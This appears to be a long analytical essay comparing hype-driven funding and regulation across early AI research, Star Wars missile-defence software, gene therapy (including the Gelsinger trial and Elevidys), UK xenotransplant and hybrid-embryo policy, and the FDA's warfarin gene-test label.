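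Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had done most to promote expert systems, told Congress that reasoning machines were the "manifest destiny" of computing. He and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a best-selling book about the Japanese challenge. McCorduck later remembered other researchers saying the two had written it to increase Feigenbaum's budget.

Britain answered Japan with the Alvey programme (1984–1990), which spent about £350 million of public and industrial money on computing. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. Rivalry with Japan explains much of this spending, but Robert Cooper of DARPA doubted that Japan's project would have the impact of the country's cars and stereos, because much of the work concerned the Japanese language. He still saw the project as a "potential political lever"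 for getting money out of Congress.

DARPA's Strategic Computing program is a clear case of the promise-requirement cycle, in which a funded promise becomes an obligation. Robert Kahn, a DARPA manager, drew up a plan in which military applications determined what the software had to do, and the software determined what computers and chips DARPA needed. Each stage depended on breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. Kahn also promised a general-purpose expert system that users could quickly adapt to any subject. The program produced useful work on speech recognition and language, but the general-purpose system never appeared, and engineers could not make the parts work together as planned.

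Computer scientists also began to organize around risk in this period. By 1983 a group from Stanford and the Xerox research centre in California had formed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which opposed military uses of computing. Its best-known dispute with the government was over missile defence.

### Software for a missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was meant to develop sensors and weapons, some of them in orbit, that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Computers would have to run the battle, and people hoped AI would help produce reliable software, though SDI was not mainly an AI programme. Because SDI promised protection, the danger was that a president might rely on a shield that would fail.

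The SDI office set up a panel to study the computing problem. Its nine members received $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). One member was David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported that he resigned on June 28, 1985, the first scientist hired by the office known to have done so. *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview in *Peace Magazine*, explains that he thought the public was being misled. He did not object to weapons research in general.

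Parnas (1985) began *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* by explaining why all large software is unreliable. In an amplifier, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can trust the design between the points they have tested, but one changed digit can make a program behave completely differently. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of possible states, but they contain many copies of small circuits that engineers can test fully, a kind of repetition that software seldom has.

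Missile defence would make the usual problems worse in six ways:

1. Programmers would have to guess what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like, and the Soviet Union could change them on the day.
2. Nobody could predict which sensors, computers and communication links would still work during an attack.
3. Nobody could test the system in realistic conditions before it was needed.
4. The battle would end before anyone could correct a mistake. The Navy sometimes flew programmers to ships by helicopter to fix software, which would be impossible here.
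5. The computers would have to meet strict deadlines without anyone knowing in advance how much they would have to calculate.
6. The software would be larger than any yet attempted, and its parts would keep changing independently.

Parnas concluded that people could never have good grounds for trusting the system. This claim is narrower than saying the system could never work, and harder to rebut. In December he told a congressional committee that the software would be vulnerable to catastrophic failure, according to *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985).

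John McCarthy, the first-named author of the Dartmouth proposal, defended the programme. In a letter that July, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. His draft article *Computing for SDI* (1985) argued that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex program.

McCarthy was right about the theory, but verification proves only that a program meets its specification. A missile defence specification would include guesses about Soviet decoys, and a program could meet it perfectly even if those guesses were wrong. Parnas also thought that the mathematics was far too cumbersome to verify programs of that size in practice.

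Other scientists told the Los Angeles Times that Parnas had judged an undeveloped idea too soon, and that the panel's job was to find problems and try to solve them. The panel's remaining members concluded in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that engineers could develop the necessary hardware and software technology "within the next several years".

The panel nevertheless accepted much of what Parnas had said. Its members called battle management the "paramount" problem in missile defence and thought software was approaching "inflexible limits" of complexity and reliability. They rejected designing the weapons first and writing the software afterwards, and preferred a system whose parts needed little coordination, so that engineers could test small parts and infer how the whole would behave.

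This was a serious answer to the testing problem. It would reduce how many parts had to work together, and a failure in one part would not necessarily spread to the others. But the argument holds only if the parts fail for different reasons, and a new decoy that fooled one group of sensors might fool all of them.

The Eastport Study Group also had a more modest goal than Reagan. It expected early deployments in the 1990s to intercept enough warheads to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, not to provide a near-perfect defence. A shield that stopped half the warheads could do that even if its software made mistakes. But it would not make nuclear weapons obsolete, and a government that believed otherwise might take risks the engineers had never meant to justify.

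The United States never built the full shield, so nobody learned whether the software would have worked. Parnas did not stop the programme. Cost, arms control and the end of the Cold War all influenced its later course.

### How cold were the AI winters?

At a 1984 AI conference, the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the big projects failed, funding vanished and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". Some people were already calling this scenario an "AI winter". The usual history now includes two winters, one in the mid-1970s and one around 1990.

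Galanos tested that history against books, papers and policy documents from the earlier booms and interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019. Nearly all the specialists were academics, many at one research centre, so the interviews provide little evidence about companies or other countries. Galanos concluded that the idea of an AI winter is too simple, because excitement moves between groups and researchers continue their work under other names.

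The managers of Britain's Alvey programme funded AI as "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that one researcher said his colleagues hated, "but we still took the money". Even Lighthill called the plans for this work "exactly right", because they were tied to industrial needs. In the United States, DARPA funded research on speech understanding from 1971 to 1976, during the supposed first AI winter. A Commerce Department assessment put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1993, with 60% of it in the United States.

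Germany also doesn't fit the usual story well. In *Artificial intelligence*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023) drew on documents and 19 interviews and found that the first winter barely affected German researchers, who were only starting to organize in the 1970s. The second winter did hurt them, because expert systems spread slowly, companies cut their AI research, and private funding for institutes fell sharply. But the boom had left behind a network of institutes, whose researchers kept working through the 1990s.

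The evidence shows that the cuts differed by country and by subject, and that work continued even when the reputation of "AI" fell. It does not show that the cuts were imaginary. Researchers who rename their projects to keep their grants are responding to a real loss of confidence, and the $900 million market figure does not measure how much governments were spending on basic research.

The habit of overpromising survived too. A specialist Galanos interviewed described a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. Engineers had warned him that speech recognition did not yet work on children's voices, but the reviewers who decided whether his university would submit his proposal wanted him to promise it anyway. They were social scientists who did not know what was feasible, and they thought he lacked ambition.

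Governments and companies that cut AI budgets did so because the results disappointed them. The cuts did not follow an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, and they did not lead to a safety regulator. The computing profession had begun to discuss hazards, and a leading journal reprinted Parnas's essays for a forum on computer risks to the public. But neither that forum nor Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility could stop a project or require a test. This was fairly reasonable at the time, since most expert systems were too limited to do much harm.

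### When the forecasts come true

Investors withdrew when AI failed to do what its developers had promised, and because it failed, the public never faced whatever dangers a successful AI would have brought. When AI works as promised, investors don't have this reason to withdraw, so greater care has to come from rules made in advance or from a reaction to harm.

The early booms are a poor guide to the present because many recent forecasts of what AI would be able to do have come true on time or early. In the late 2010s, some of the researchers Galanos interviewed feared another AI winter, and one expected a gradual cooling as self-driving cars fell behind schedule, but investment grew enormously.

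Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024), in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, expected progress to be incremental and argued that nobody can validate the grand predictions about AI. Their expectation of incremental progress has held up poorly for AI capabilities. Their claim about validation is too sweeping, since anyone could see in 1967 that Simon's chess prediction had failed.

Their doubts about social and economic benefits are harder to dismiss. Organizations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new technology, and the costs of those changes are uncertain. A forecast that computers will prove important theorems can therefore come true years before anyone knows whether AI will defeat most diseases or multiply economic growth.

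## Gene therapy since 1990

Like early AI, gene therapy ran on promises for years before it worked, but its developers had to test it on people.

Many inherited diseases are caused by one faulty gene, which leaves the body unable to make a protein it needs. Gene therapy tries to supply a working copy. Researchers usually put the copy into a vector, a virus they have altered so that it can enter cells but not multiply. They either inject the vector into the patient or remove some of the patient's cells, treat them with it, and put them back. By 1990 biologists could identify and copy genes, and viruses were already good at getting into cells, so a lifelong cure from a single dose seemed close. That year a team led by French Anderson treated Ashanthi DeSilva, a young girl with a severe immune deficiency, and newspapers called it a breakthrough. But she was also taking a drug that replaced her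 missing enzyme. In Distillations' *Gene Therapy's Dark Ages* (2025), the blood specialist Stuart Orkin says the gene therapy did not cure her.

### The warning in 1995

By June 1995, a committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved 106 gene therapy studies, and 597 people had taken part. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year on the field, and companies were spending more. NIH director Harold Varmus asked a panel whether the money was well spent. *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) found that no study had definitely shown a benefit to patients. Researchers had not even permanently corrected a genetic disease in a mouse by treating its ordinary body cells.

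The panel blamed "overselling" by investigators and their sponsors for the public's belief that the treatments already worked. It worried that people with cystic fibrosis might take less care of their lungs while they waited for a cure, and that couples might decide to have children because they expected one. It also found that most studies were too badly designed to produce much useful knowledge, and wrote that low standards "cannot be excused by unbridled enthusiasm". The panel wrote this before anything had gone badly wrong, which makes it good evidence that hope was affecting how researchers worked.

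Orkin and Motulsky did not ask for a halt. They thought human studies were necessary because animals often respond differently. Their example was adenovirus, a common cold virus that researchers used as a vector. Patients with cystic fibrosis had reacted to it more strongly than anyone expected.

Companies had mixed feelings about the criticism. Alan Smith, head of research at Genzyme, agreed that the field needed more basic research and that hype did not help. But he told Kathryn Brown, in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*, that "part of running a business is getting funded". The NIH moved some money into basic research, but clinical work kept growing. There were 372 registered trials and more than 4,000 patients by February 2000, according to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*.

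### The trial at the University of Pennsylvania

Ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) is a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia, a toxic product of digesting protein. Babies born without it usually fall into a coma within days, and without a liver transplant only about half live to age five. People with a partial deficiency can often manage it with drugs and a low-protein diet.

James Wilson, who directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, planned a trial with Mark Batshaw, an expert on the disease, and the surgeon Steven Raper. They wanted to find a safe dose of an adenovirus carrying the OTC gene, and did not expect it to help the participants. They first planned to enroll dying newborns, but decided against it because parents in such a crisis could hardly consent freely and doctors would struggle to tell the effects of the virus from those of the disease. Instead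 they recruited adults with mild deficiency, who could understand the risks but had little to gain from a trial that put their fairly normal lives at risk. Members of the NIH committee questioned this choice before approving the trial by 12 votes to one, with four abstentions. Steinbrook thinks either choice was defensible.

The trial had six dose groups, usually of three people, and each group received about three times as much virus per kilogram as the one before. The highest dose was one-seventeenth of the dose at which an earlier version of the virus had killed monkeys. The newer version had also done less damage in mice. In *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (2009), Wilson recalls that the team believed it had a 100- to 1,000-fold safety margin. The lower dose accounts for only a factor of 17, so the remaining factor of roughly 6 to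 60 depended on the improvement in mice carrying over to people.

The trial's rules required it to stop if a single participant had a severe ("Grade III") reaction. *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), a letter to Wilson from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists participants whose liver enzymes rose to Grade III levels without the trial stopping. One had enzyme levels 5.5 and 7.9 times the normal upper limit in June 1998. That August, Wilson told the university's ethics board that the treatment had caused no significant toxicity. In August 1999 he wrote that "all participants have remained well", though more of them had had severe reactions by then.

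There were also warning signs in animals. In October 1998 a monkey that had received the trial's vector developed a dangerous clotting disorder, and researchers put down two others that had received related versions. Wilson says the animals given the trial's version survived. He also says his team thought the results added nothing new and could wait for an annual report, but the FDA disagreed.

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, whose partial deficiency was under control. He told a friend he was joining the trial "to save the babies". On September 13, 1999, he became the second person to receive the highest dose. The first, a 19-year-old woman, had developed a fever and flu-like symptoms. Gelsinger's immune system reacted violently to the virus, his organs failed, and he died 98 hours after the infusion.

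Investigators and the FDA still disagreed about whether Gelsinger should have been in the trial. The rules required an ammonia level below 70 micromoles. The FDA letter does not name participants, but it describes a man, apparently Gelsinger, with readings of 114 and 91 in the three days before treatment. Wilson replied that the rules did not specify when the level had to be below 70, and that the doctors considered such fluctuations medically unimportant. Nobody has shown that the ammonia contributed to Gelsinger's death.

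The consent form included a warning that liver inflammation could be life-threatening. But the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson (2010) found in *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* that it omitted a statement about monkeys dying, which had been in the version regulators reviewed in 1995. The form also left out the chills and vomiting that most earlier participants had suffered. James Wilson admitted to the FDA that it should have included several of the missing risks. Gelsinger's father, Paul, later said that his conversations with Batshaw had led him to believe the treatment was already working in people. He learned otherwise at a public meeting three months after his son's death.

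### Money and penalties

Wilson had helped found Genovo, which had rights to his discoveries and gave his institute more than $4 million a year. He and his family owned 30% of the company in non-voting shares. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, his shares were worth about $13.5 million on paper, though he says he made much less. The consent form disclosed that he had a financial interest but not how large it was.

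Wilson denied that money had affected any clinical decision. He pointed out that Genovo did not sponsor the trial, and that OTC deficiency was too rare to be much of a market. But a vector that worked in the liver could have treated many other diseases, and he later accepted that success might have raised the company's value. He concluded that the influence of money on a trial is "very difficult to rule out".

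In January 2000 the FDA stopped all human trials at the institute, and in 2002 it accused Wilson of having "repeatedly and deliberately violated federal regulations". The case ended in a civil settlement in 2005. According to Penn Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), the university paid $517,496 and Batshaw's hospital in Washington paid $514,622. Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years, and Batshaw and Raper worked under supervision for three. None of them admitted the allegations, and no hearing decided whether the violations were deliberate. Wilson has since conceded that some of the allegations had merit and called the rule-breaking "inexcusable", but he maintains that nobody could have predicted Gelsinger's reaction.

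### Wilson's account of enthusiasm

The settlement also required Wilson to write about what he had learned. In an interview for Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009), he described researchers as "drawn into the simplicity of the concept". The team had continued after the early liver reactions because its animal work had led it to expect them and it thought it could manage them. He said that if he had asked himself in 1999 whether the worst case would be acceptable, he would not have gone ahead.

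On this account, Wilson did not look at a serious danger and accept it for the sake of future cures. He underestimated the danger.

Wilson gave stem-cell researchers the same warning in a 2009 essay for *Science*, after the FDA had allowed the first trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells. Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) summarizes his explanation for gene therapy's rush into human trials. Simple models suggested that it "ought to" work, charities had "fervent hopes" of curing lethal diseases, and investors funded treatments without results. He thought stem cells were under similar pressure. Extracts from the essay in First Things' *Even the Scientists Now Criticize the ESCR Hype* describe patient groups with their own lobbyists, and a television programme that illustrated the trial with faked footage of the paralysed actor Christopher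 Reeve walking. Another extract, in *Science publishes warning against embryo stem cell hype* (2009), describes a boy who developed brain tumours after a Russian clinic injected him with fetal stem cells. Both outlets opposed embryo research, which gave them a reason to publicize the essay.

Wilson also had an interest in this explanation, because being carried away by hope sounds better than being careless or greedy, and it spreads the blame to charities, reporters and investors. The explanation doesn't account for why his reports to the ethics board were wrong. He also did not become a permanent sceptic. In Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *A Scientist's View from the Front Lines* (2011), he declared the field's technical challenges "overcome" while holding shares in a company connected with newer vectors.

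The 1995 panel's findings support him, though, because it saw the same enthusiasm when nobody needed an excuse. Ordinary understaffing also played a part. Each research nurse at his institute handled up to three trials, and a quality-control group of at most seven people covered up to seven trials. Poor reporting was also common elsewhere. After Gelsinger's death, federal agencies learned of 691 deaths and illnesses among volunteers in gene therapy studies. Researchers had reported only 39 of them promptly. Many of those volunteers were already very ill, so the treatments did not necessarily cause the harm. Wilson's shares in Genovo can't explain the reporting failures at other institutions.

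### Leukaemia, lost funding and safer vectors

The FDA and NIH increased inspections and tightened reporting rules. They advised more caution with adenovirus vectors, which a quarter of registered trials were using, but did not ban them.

The next setback involved 10 or 11 children (accounts differ) whom French doctors had treated for a faulty gene on the X chromosome that left them with no working immune system. Nearly all of them gained substantial immunity, but in 2002 one developed leukaemia. Three more eventually did, and one of the four died. The doctors had used a retrovirus, which inserts the genes it carries into a cell's DNA at unpredictable places, and in the children who developed leukaemia it had switched on a nearby gene that can cause cancer. Wilson argued that the children as a group were still much better off than they would have been without gene therapy. Unlike Gelsinger,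 they had been very ill, and the treatment had a real chance of helping them.

Gene therapy lost funding and support, partly because of Gelsinger's death. The biotechnology bubble had also burst, and investors were tired of waiting for the cures they had heard about. Jennifer Doudna, who later helped invent the gene-editing tool CRISPR, told Distillations that scientists did not want the words "gene therapy" in their grant applications, much as AI researchers had once renamed their projects.

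Wilson's laboratory turned to adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which usually provoke a weaker immune response than adenoviruses. It chose to make safer vectors more efficient rather than make efficient vectors safer. It found about 120 new AAVs and shared them with some 700 researchers. Other groups developed vectors from HIV that could treat cells the older retroviruses could not.

In 2017 the FDA approved Kymriah, which alters a patient's immune cells to attack leukaemia, and Luxturna, an AAV treatment for an inherited form of blindness. In 2019 it approved Zolgensma for spinal muscular atrophy, which had been the leading genetic cause of infant death. By 2021 a small trial of a treatment for Gelsinger's disease had helped some patients without serious safety problems, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

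It is hard to say how many people died because these treatments did not arrive sooner. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable. The early vectors either provoked dangerous immune reactions or carried genes into too few cells, so more trials with them would have produced few cures. Zolgensma uses AAV9, one of the vectors Wilson's laboratory found after it gave up on adenovirus. Stopping his trials protected volunteers and also pushed an able group towards a better method.

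The loss of research money is harder to defend. Laboratories needed it to develop safer vectors, and cutting it hurt the people trying to solve the problem as well as those who had caused it. Some children with fatal diseases probably died waiting for treatments that steadier funding would have delivered earlier. Strict limits on human trials, with continued support for basic research, would have been a narrower correction and close to what Orkin and Motulsky recommended in 1995.

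### Elevidys

AAVs are safer than adenoviruses at similar doses, but some diseases need far larger doses. In 2018 Wilson reported nerve and liver damage in animals given very large doses of AAV. Duchenne muscular dystrophy calls for such doses because the vector has to reach muscles throughout the body. Boys with Duchenne lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Most lose the ability to walk by their early teens and die as young adults.

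Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, uses an AAV to deliver a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin. Its dose contains more than 200 times as many viral particles per kilogram as Gelsinger's did, though the viruses are too different for this to measure relative danger. In June 2023 the FDA granted it accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could still walk. Accelerated approval allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease based on a laboratory measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Treated boys made the shortened protein, but an earlier randomized trial had not shown that they moved significantly better overall. The FDA's outside advisers had voted 8 to 6 in favour. Peter Marks, who ran the responsible FDA centre, overruled his reviewers to approve it.

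Sarepta's larger trial, with 125 boys, missed its main goal that October. After a year, treated boys scored about two-thirds of a point better than the placebo group on a 34-point movement scale, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Some secondary measures, such as the time boys took to stand up from the floor, looked better. In June 2024 Marks overruled his staff again and extended approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. As in promissory regulation, the decision relied on expected benefit where evidence was lacking.

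In March and June 2025, Sarepta disclosed the deaths of two teenagers who could not walk and had died of liver failure after receiving its gene therapy Elevidys. It then stopped supplying the drug to patients who could not walk. In July the public learned that a 51-year-old man had also died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus. The FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused, then agreed three days later. Within another week, after looking into the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil that the treating doctor considered unrelated to the drug, the FDA said Sarepta could resume supplying boys who could walk. European regulators had just recommended against approving Elevidys because its trial had not shown an effect on movement. In November the FDA withdrew its approval for patients who could not walk and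 added its most serious kind of warning to the label.

Many parents had asked for the drug throughout, and some campaigned for its return in July. Their case is strong, because a boy with Duchenne loses muscle he may never regain while regulators wait for better evidence. A 2014 survey led by the social scientist Holly Peay found that people caring for boys with the disease would accept a serious risk for a treatment that slowed it, even if it did not lengthen life. That is a considered preference, and a regulator who ignored it would put their own tolerance for risk in place of the family's.

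But Peay also told Scientific American, for *We Need to Ground Truth Assumptions about Gene Therapy*, that patients often believe a trial will heal them even after researchers explain that it may not, and that some investigators hype their trials. Families considering Elevidys could not weigh its risks against a known benefit, because the size of the benefit was the main point in dispute. The drug also causes a boy's body to make antibodies that would probably block a later treatment using a similar virus. Parents make this choice for young sons, which complicates the comparison with an adult accepting risky surgery, an analogy some writers now apply to AI.

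In January 2026 Sarepta reported that, three years after treatment, boys from its larger trial were declining much more slowly than similar untreated boys in other studies. If the difference is real, some of those who waited for stronger evidence lost abilities they might have kept. The trial's original placebo group could not provide an untreated comparison at three years, because most of those boys had received Elevidys after the first year.

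## Regulators who acted on biomedical promises

When Peter Marks approved Elevidys against his reviewers' advice, he was deciding about one drug. Regulators can also take up the promises of a whole field. Brown and Beynon-Jones (2012), in *'Reflex regulation'*, compare British policy on animal-to-human transplants in the 1990s with policy on human-animal hybrid embryos a decade later. They argue that officials handled both by reflex:

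- Officials mostly accepted the claims of scientists who had a stake in the technology.
- They hurried, because those scientists described the benefits as imminent.
- They made rules that were poorly suited to technologies that develop over decades.
- They forgot how earlier promises had turned out.

### Pig organs

Imutran hoped to start human trials in 1996, but the surgeon Sir Roy Calne of Cambridge University called the scientific barriers "formidable" in Times Higher Education's *Man with pig kidney is a 'long way' off* (1996).

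In January 1997 the UK health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, published the Kennedy report and in effect banned human trials of pig transplants, according to The Pharma Letter's *UK to ban pig transplants to humans says Dorrell*. A minister later told Parliament that Kennedy's group thought scientists knew too little about whether pig viruses could infect people (Hansard, 1997). Dorrell also set up an interim authority to regulate the field "until a suitable opportunity for primary legislation arises" (Hansard, 1997).

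The promise of pig organs seems to have made ministers quickly set up an interim authority to regulate transplants that looked imminent, though they did not relax the rules for patients. According to Progress Educational Trust's *First xenotransplantation trials within a year*, the authority's planned guidelines included a ban on recipients having children, and Imutran was meanwhile talking to hospitals about trials. Those trials never took place, and the government closed the authority in 2006 and issued guidance instead.

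Nobody had performed a xenotransplant in the United Kingdom by December 2025, according to ISOU (2025), a group that advises the government on organ transplants. Nearly 29 years after Dorrell's announcement, British law still did not clearly cover whole animal organs. This legal gap is the strongest evidence in the case for the complaint about ill-fitting rules.

ISOU returned to the subject because American surgeons have been transplanting hearts and kidneys from gene-edited pigs since 2022. The early transplants each worked for about 60 days. ISOU wants the government to restore the 2006 guidance, allow transplants only in clinical trials, and start with adults. It also notes that treatments using pig cells may be ready before whole organs. Its report describes the earlier disappointment, which therefore hasn't been completely forgotten.

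When regulators imposed the ban in 1997, they could not have known whether the viruses built into pig DNA would infect people, and a patient who accepts a risky transplant can't consent for strangers who might catch a virus. The ban may look too cautious with hindsight, because ISOU reports no known case of such an infection, and between 400 and 500 people on British waiting lists die each year for lack of an organ. But the ban probably caused few deaths, because researchers had not solved the problem of rejection.

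### Hybrid embryos

The dispute over hybrid embryos was mostly about morality. Researchers at King's College London and Newcastle University wanted to remove the nucleus from an animal egg, insert genetic material from a patient's cell, and let the embryo develop until they could collect stem cells. These cells would carry the patient's disease, so scientists could use them to study the disease or test drugs. Animal eggs were much easier to obtain than human ones.

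In December 2006 the government proposed to ban these embryos for the time being. The House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology objected in April 2007, calling the plans "potentially harmful to UK science" in its *Fifth Report* (2007). The committee found the embryos "necessary for research" and wanted regulators to license some of the work immediately. It also wanted to ban growing the embryos beyond 14 days or implanting them in a woman.

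Charities had told the committee about many possible benefits. Cancer Research UK hoped stem cells might replace tissue lost to surgery, while the Alzheimer's and Multiple Sclerosis societies spoke more modestly of "laboratory tools". According to the Progress Educational Trust, 223 medical charities and patient groups signed a letter asking Tony Blair not to ban the technique.

Members of the public who answered a government consultation were much less keen. Of the 336 responses on the question, 277 opposed the embryos. The Select Committee on Science and Technology pointed out that 227 of the opponents also seemed to oppose research on human embryos, which was already legal. That was a fair reason to give the total less weight, and people who answer consultations are rarely typical of the public.

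Parliament allowed hybrid embryos in a law that came into force in October 2009. That month, The Independent's *Vital embryo research driven out of Britain* reported that all three licensed projects had ended for lack of funding. The Newcastle team had made 278 hybrid embryos before it gave up. The heads of the research councils had warned Parliament against a ban, but the councils' own committees declined to fund the work.

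The councils denied that moral objections had influenced the decisions. A more likely explanation is that scientists had found a better method. By late 2007, while Parliament was considering the law, they could turn ordinary human skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, without using an egg or an embryo. In Progress Educational Trust's *Lack of funding threatens progress in admixed embryo research*, the head of the Medical Research Council said that "fighting for the right to carry out such research" did not entitle the research to priority. That is reasonable, since someone can want research to be legal without thinking it is the best use of a grant.

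This case only partly fits the theory of reflex regulation. MPs did accept claims about why the embryos were needed, and a rival method soon made those claims outdated. But the government's first response was to ban the work, which the committee thought was a knee-jerk reaction to a badly run consultation, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Embryos, hybrid embryos and UK law*. If Parliament's decision to permit the work was a mistake, it did little harm, because hardly anyone went on to do it.

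### The warfarin gene test

The FDA went further than British officials by promoting a technology itself. Hogarth and Martin coined the term "promissory regulation" for this in *The ratio of vision to data*. In their account, a regulator committed to a technology's potential starts building a market for it. Ordinary deregulation removes old requirements, but this kind of regulator may also write new guidance, and even a new theory of what counts as evidence.

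Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much of it causes dangerous bleeding, and the right dose varies a lot between people. Doctors start with an estimate and adjust it, sometimes for weeks, based on how long the patient's blood takes to clot. They express this as an international normalized ratio, or INR, which should be between 2 and 3 for most patients. Two genes explain part of the variation in dose. *CYP2C9* affects how quickly the body breaks the drug down, and *VKORC1* affects how sensitive the patient is to it. Testing for variants of these genes might let doctors start closer to the right dose.

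In 2003, the year scientists finished sequencing the human genome, the FDA began adding genetic information to the labels of drugs already on sale. Warfarin was an attractive candidate because only insulin sent more Americans to emergency rooms with drug reactions. A genetic test for warfarin patients would also be a public success for "personalized medicine", the idea of choosing treatments to suit a patient's genes.

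Larry Lesko, who led the FDA's work on the subject, doubted that anyone would run large randomized trials. He argued that the agency often revised labels without perfect evidence, and that a "preponderance of evidence" was enough. He also thought doctors had a right to know what the FDA knew about the genes. His colleague Janet Woodcock added that trials compare a new test with excellent care, which most warfarin patients don't get, so a trial might miss a benefit to ordinary patients.

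An advisory committee unanimously recommended a new label in November 2005. The FDA issued it in August 2007 and held a press conference, which it rarely does for a label. The label stated that the genes might help doctors choose a first dose, but it gave no exact doses and did not recommend testing. A reporter told the officials that "you really want it both ways". The criticism was fair, because the commissioner was presenting the label as a step towards personalized medicine while Woodcock was saying that the test might not become standard care.

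Many of those who would have to use or pay for the test objected. The American College of Chest Physicians advised against it until randomized trials showed a benefit. The insurers Aetna and Blue Cross Blue Shield said nobody had shown that it improved patients' health. Even Francis Collins, who had led the Human Genome Project, called for well-designed trials. In 2009 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, agreed to cover the test only for patients in randomized trials.

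The FDA updated the label again in January 2010, adding dose ranges for different genetic variants. It drew on a study in which patients who took the test had 31–44% fewer hospital admissions than those who did not. But the researchers had not assigned patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Two randomized trials published in 2013 had different results. One, reported in *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel, French et al., 2013), enrolled 1,015 American patients. Doctors calculated the first doses for one group from genes and clinical facts such as age, and for the other group from clinical facts alone. Over the first four weeks, the first group spent 45.2% of the time in the right INR range and the second group 45.4%. The results made a benefit of more than about three percentage points unlikely.

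*A Randomized Trial of Genotype-Guided Dosing of Warfarin* (Pirmohamed, Burnside and colleagues, 2013) found a clear benefit from gene testing among 455 European patients. Those who took the test spent 67.4% of the first 12 weeks with their blood clotting in the target range, against 60.3% for the rest, a difference of about six days. But the comparison group received standard starting doses, not doses calculated from each patient's clinical details, so some of the improvement may have come from the calculation and not from the genetic information.

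The two trials also recruited different people. According to *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics*, almost all the patients in the European trial were white, while 27% of those in the American trial were African American. Kimmel and colleagues found that the gene test made dosing worse for Black patients, who were in range 35.2% of the time with the test and 43.5% without it. Chance might explain this, but the researchers had planned the comparison in advance. Earlier trials had included almost no Black patients, so if doctors had adopted the test widely in 2007, they might have harmed some of these patients without noticing.

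Later evidence has been more favorable to the FDA. A 2017 American trial called GIFT followed about 1,600 older people having hip or knee replacements, and 10.8% of the gene-tested group had a bad outcome, compared with 14.7% of the others. Most of the difference came from blood tests showing too much warfarin rather than from bleeding or clots. *Implementation of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin with point-of-care genetic testing* reports that patients at three British clinics that introduced the test spent 62.7% of the time in range, compared with 55.3% at similar clinics, but the study was not randomized.

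Even so, *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions* notes that cardiology and chest-medicine guidelines do not recommend the test for people starting warfarin. Doctors increasingly prescribe newer drugs instead of warfarin. An industry executive told Hogarth and Martin in 2011 that "pharmacogenetics is dead and warfarin killed it".

The promise of genomics influenced the FDA, whose commissioners cited it directly, but the agency also had other motives. Officials appointed by President George W. Bush wanted to reduce the evidence required of drug companies, and the government hoped to lead the world in biotechnology. After an earlier gene test from Roche failed commercially, some people in the industry said they needed the FDA's help to create demand. The FDA also relaxed its standards less than its critics implied. It normally approves diagnostic tests without proof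 that they improve health, and Hogarth and Martin accept that the evidence justified changing the label. FDA officials went beyond that evidence when they urged doctors to use the test.

### Approving first and learning later

Doctors had used warfarin for decades, so the FDA at least knew the drug. Regulators have much less experience with regenerative medicine, which uses living cells, tissues or genes to repair the body. Even so, *Accelerating Innovation* (Webster, 2019) describes governments in several countries trying to approve such products faster.

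Webster thinks uncertainty helps to explain this. Living cells are hard to standardize, animal experiments may not predict effects in people, and researchers are still working out how to measure results. A regulator who waited for settled methods might wait a very long time. Instead, regulators let patients use a product while they are still assessing the evidence and dangers and working out the rules. Webster calls this "regulation-in-the-making" and "risk-in-the-making".

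Since 2014, Japan has let companies sell a regenerative treatment once early trials suggest that it is safe. They then have up to seven years to show that it works, and health insurance can pay for it in the meantime. Britain has created a fast track for products that it considers "transformative", so how quickly a product reaches patients depends partly on the size of its expected benefit.

The US accelerated approval pathway, which the FDA used for Elevidys, dates from 1992. Approvals based on thinner evidence have become more common overall. Hogarth and Martin cite a finding that the share of new drugs the FDA approved without randomized trials rose from 4% in 1995 to 17% in 2017.

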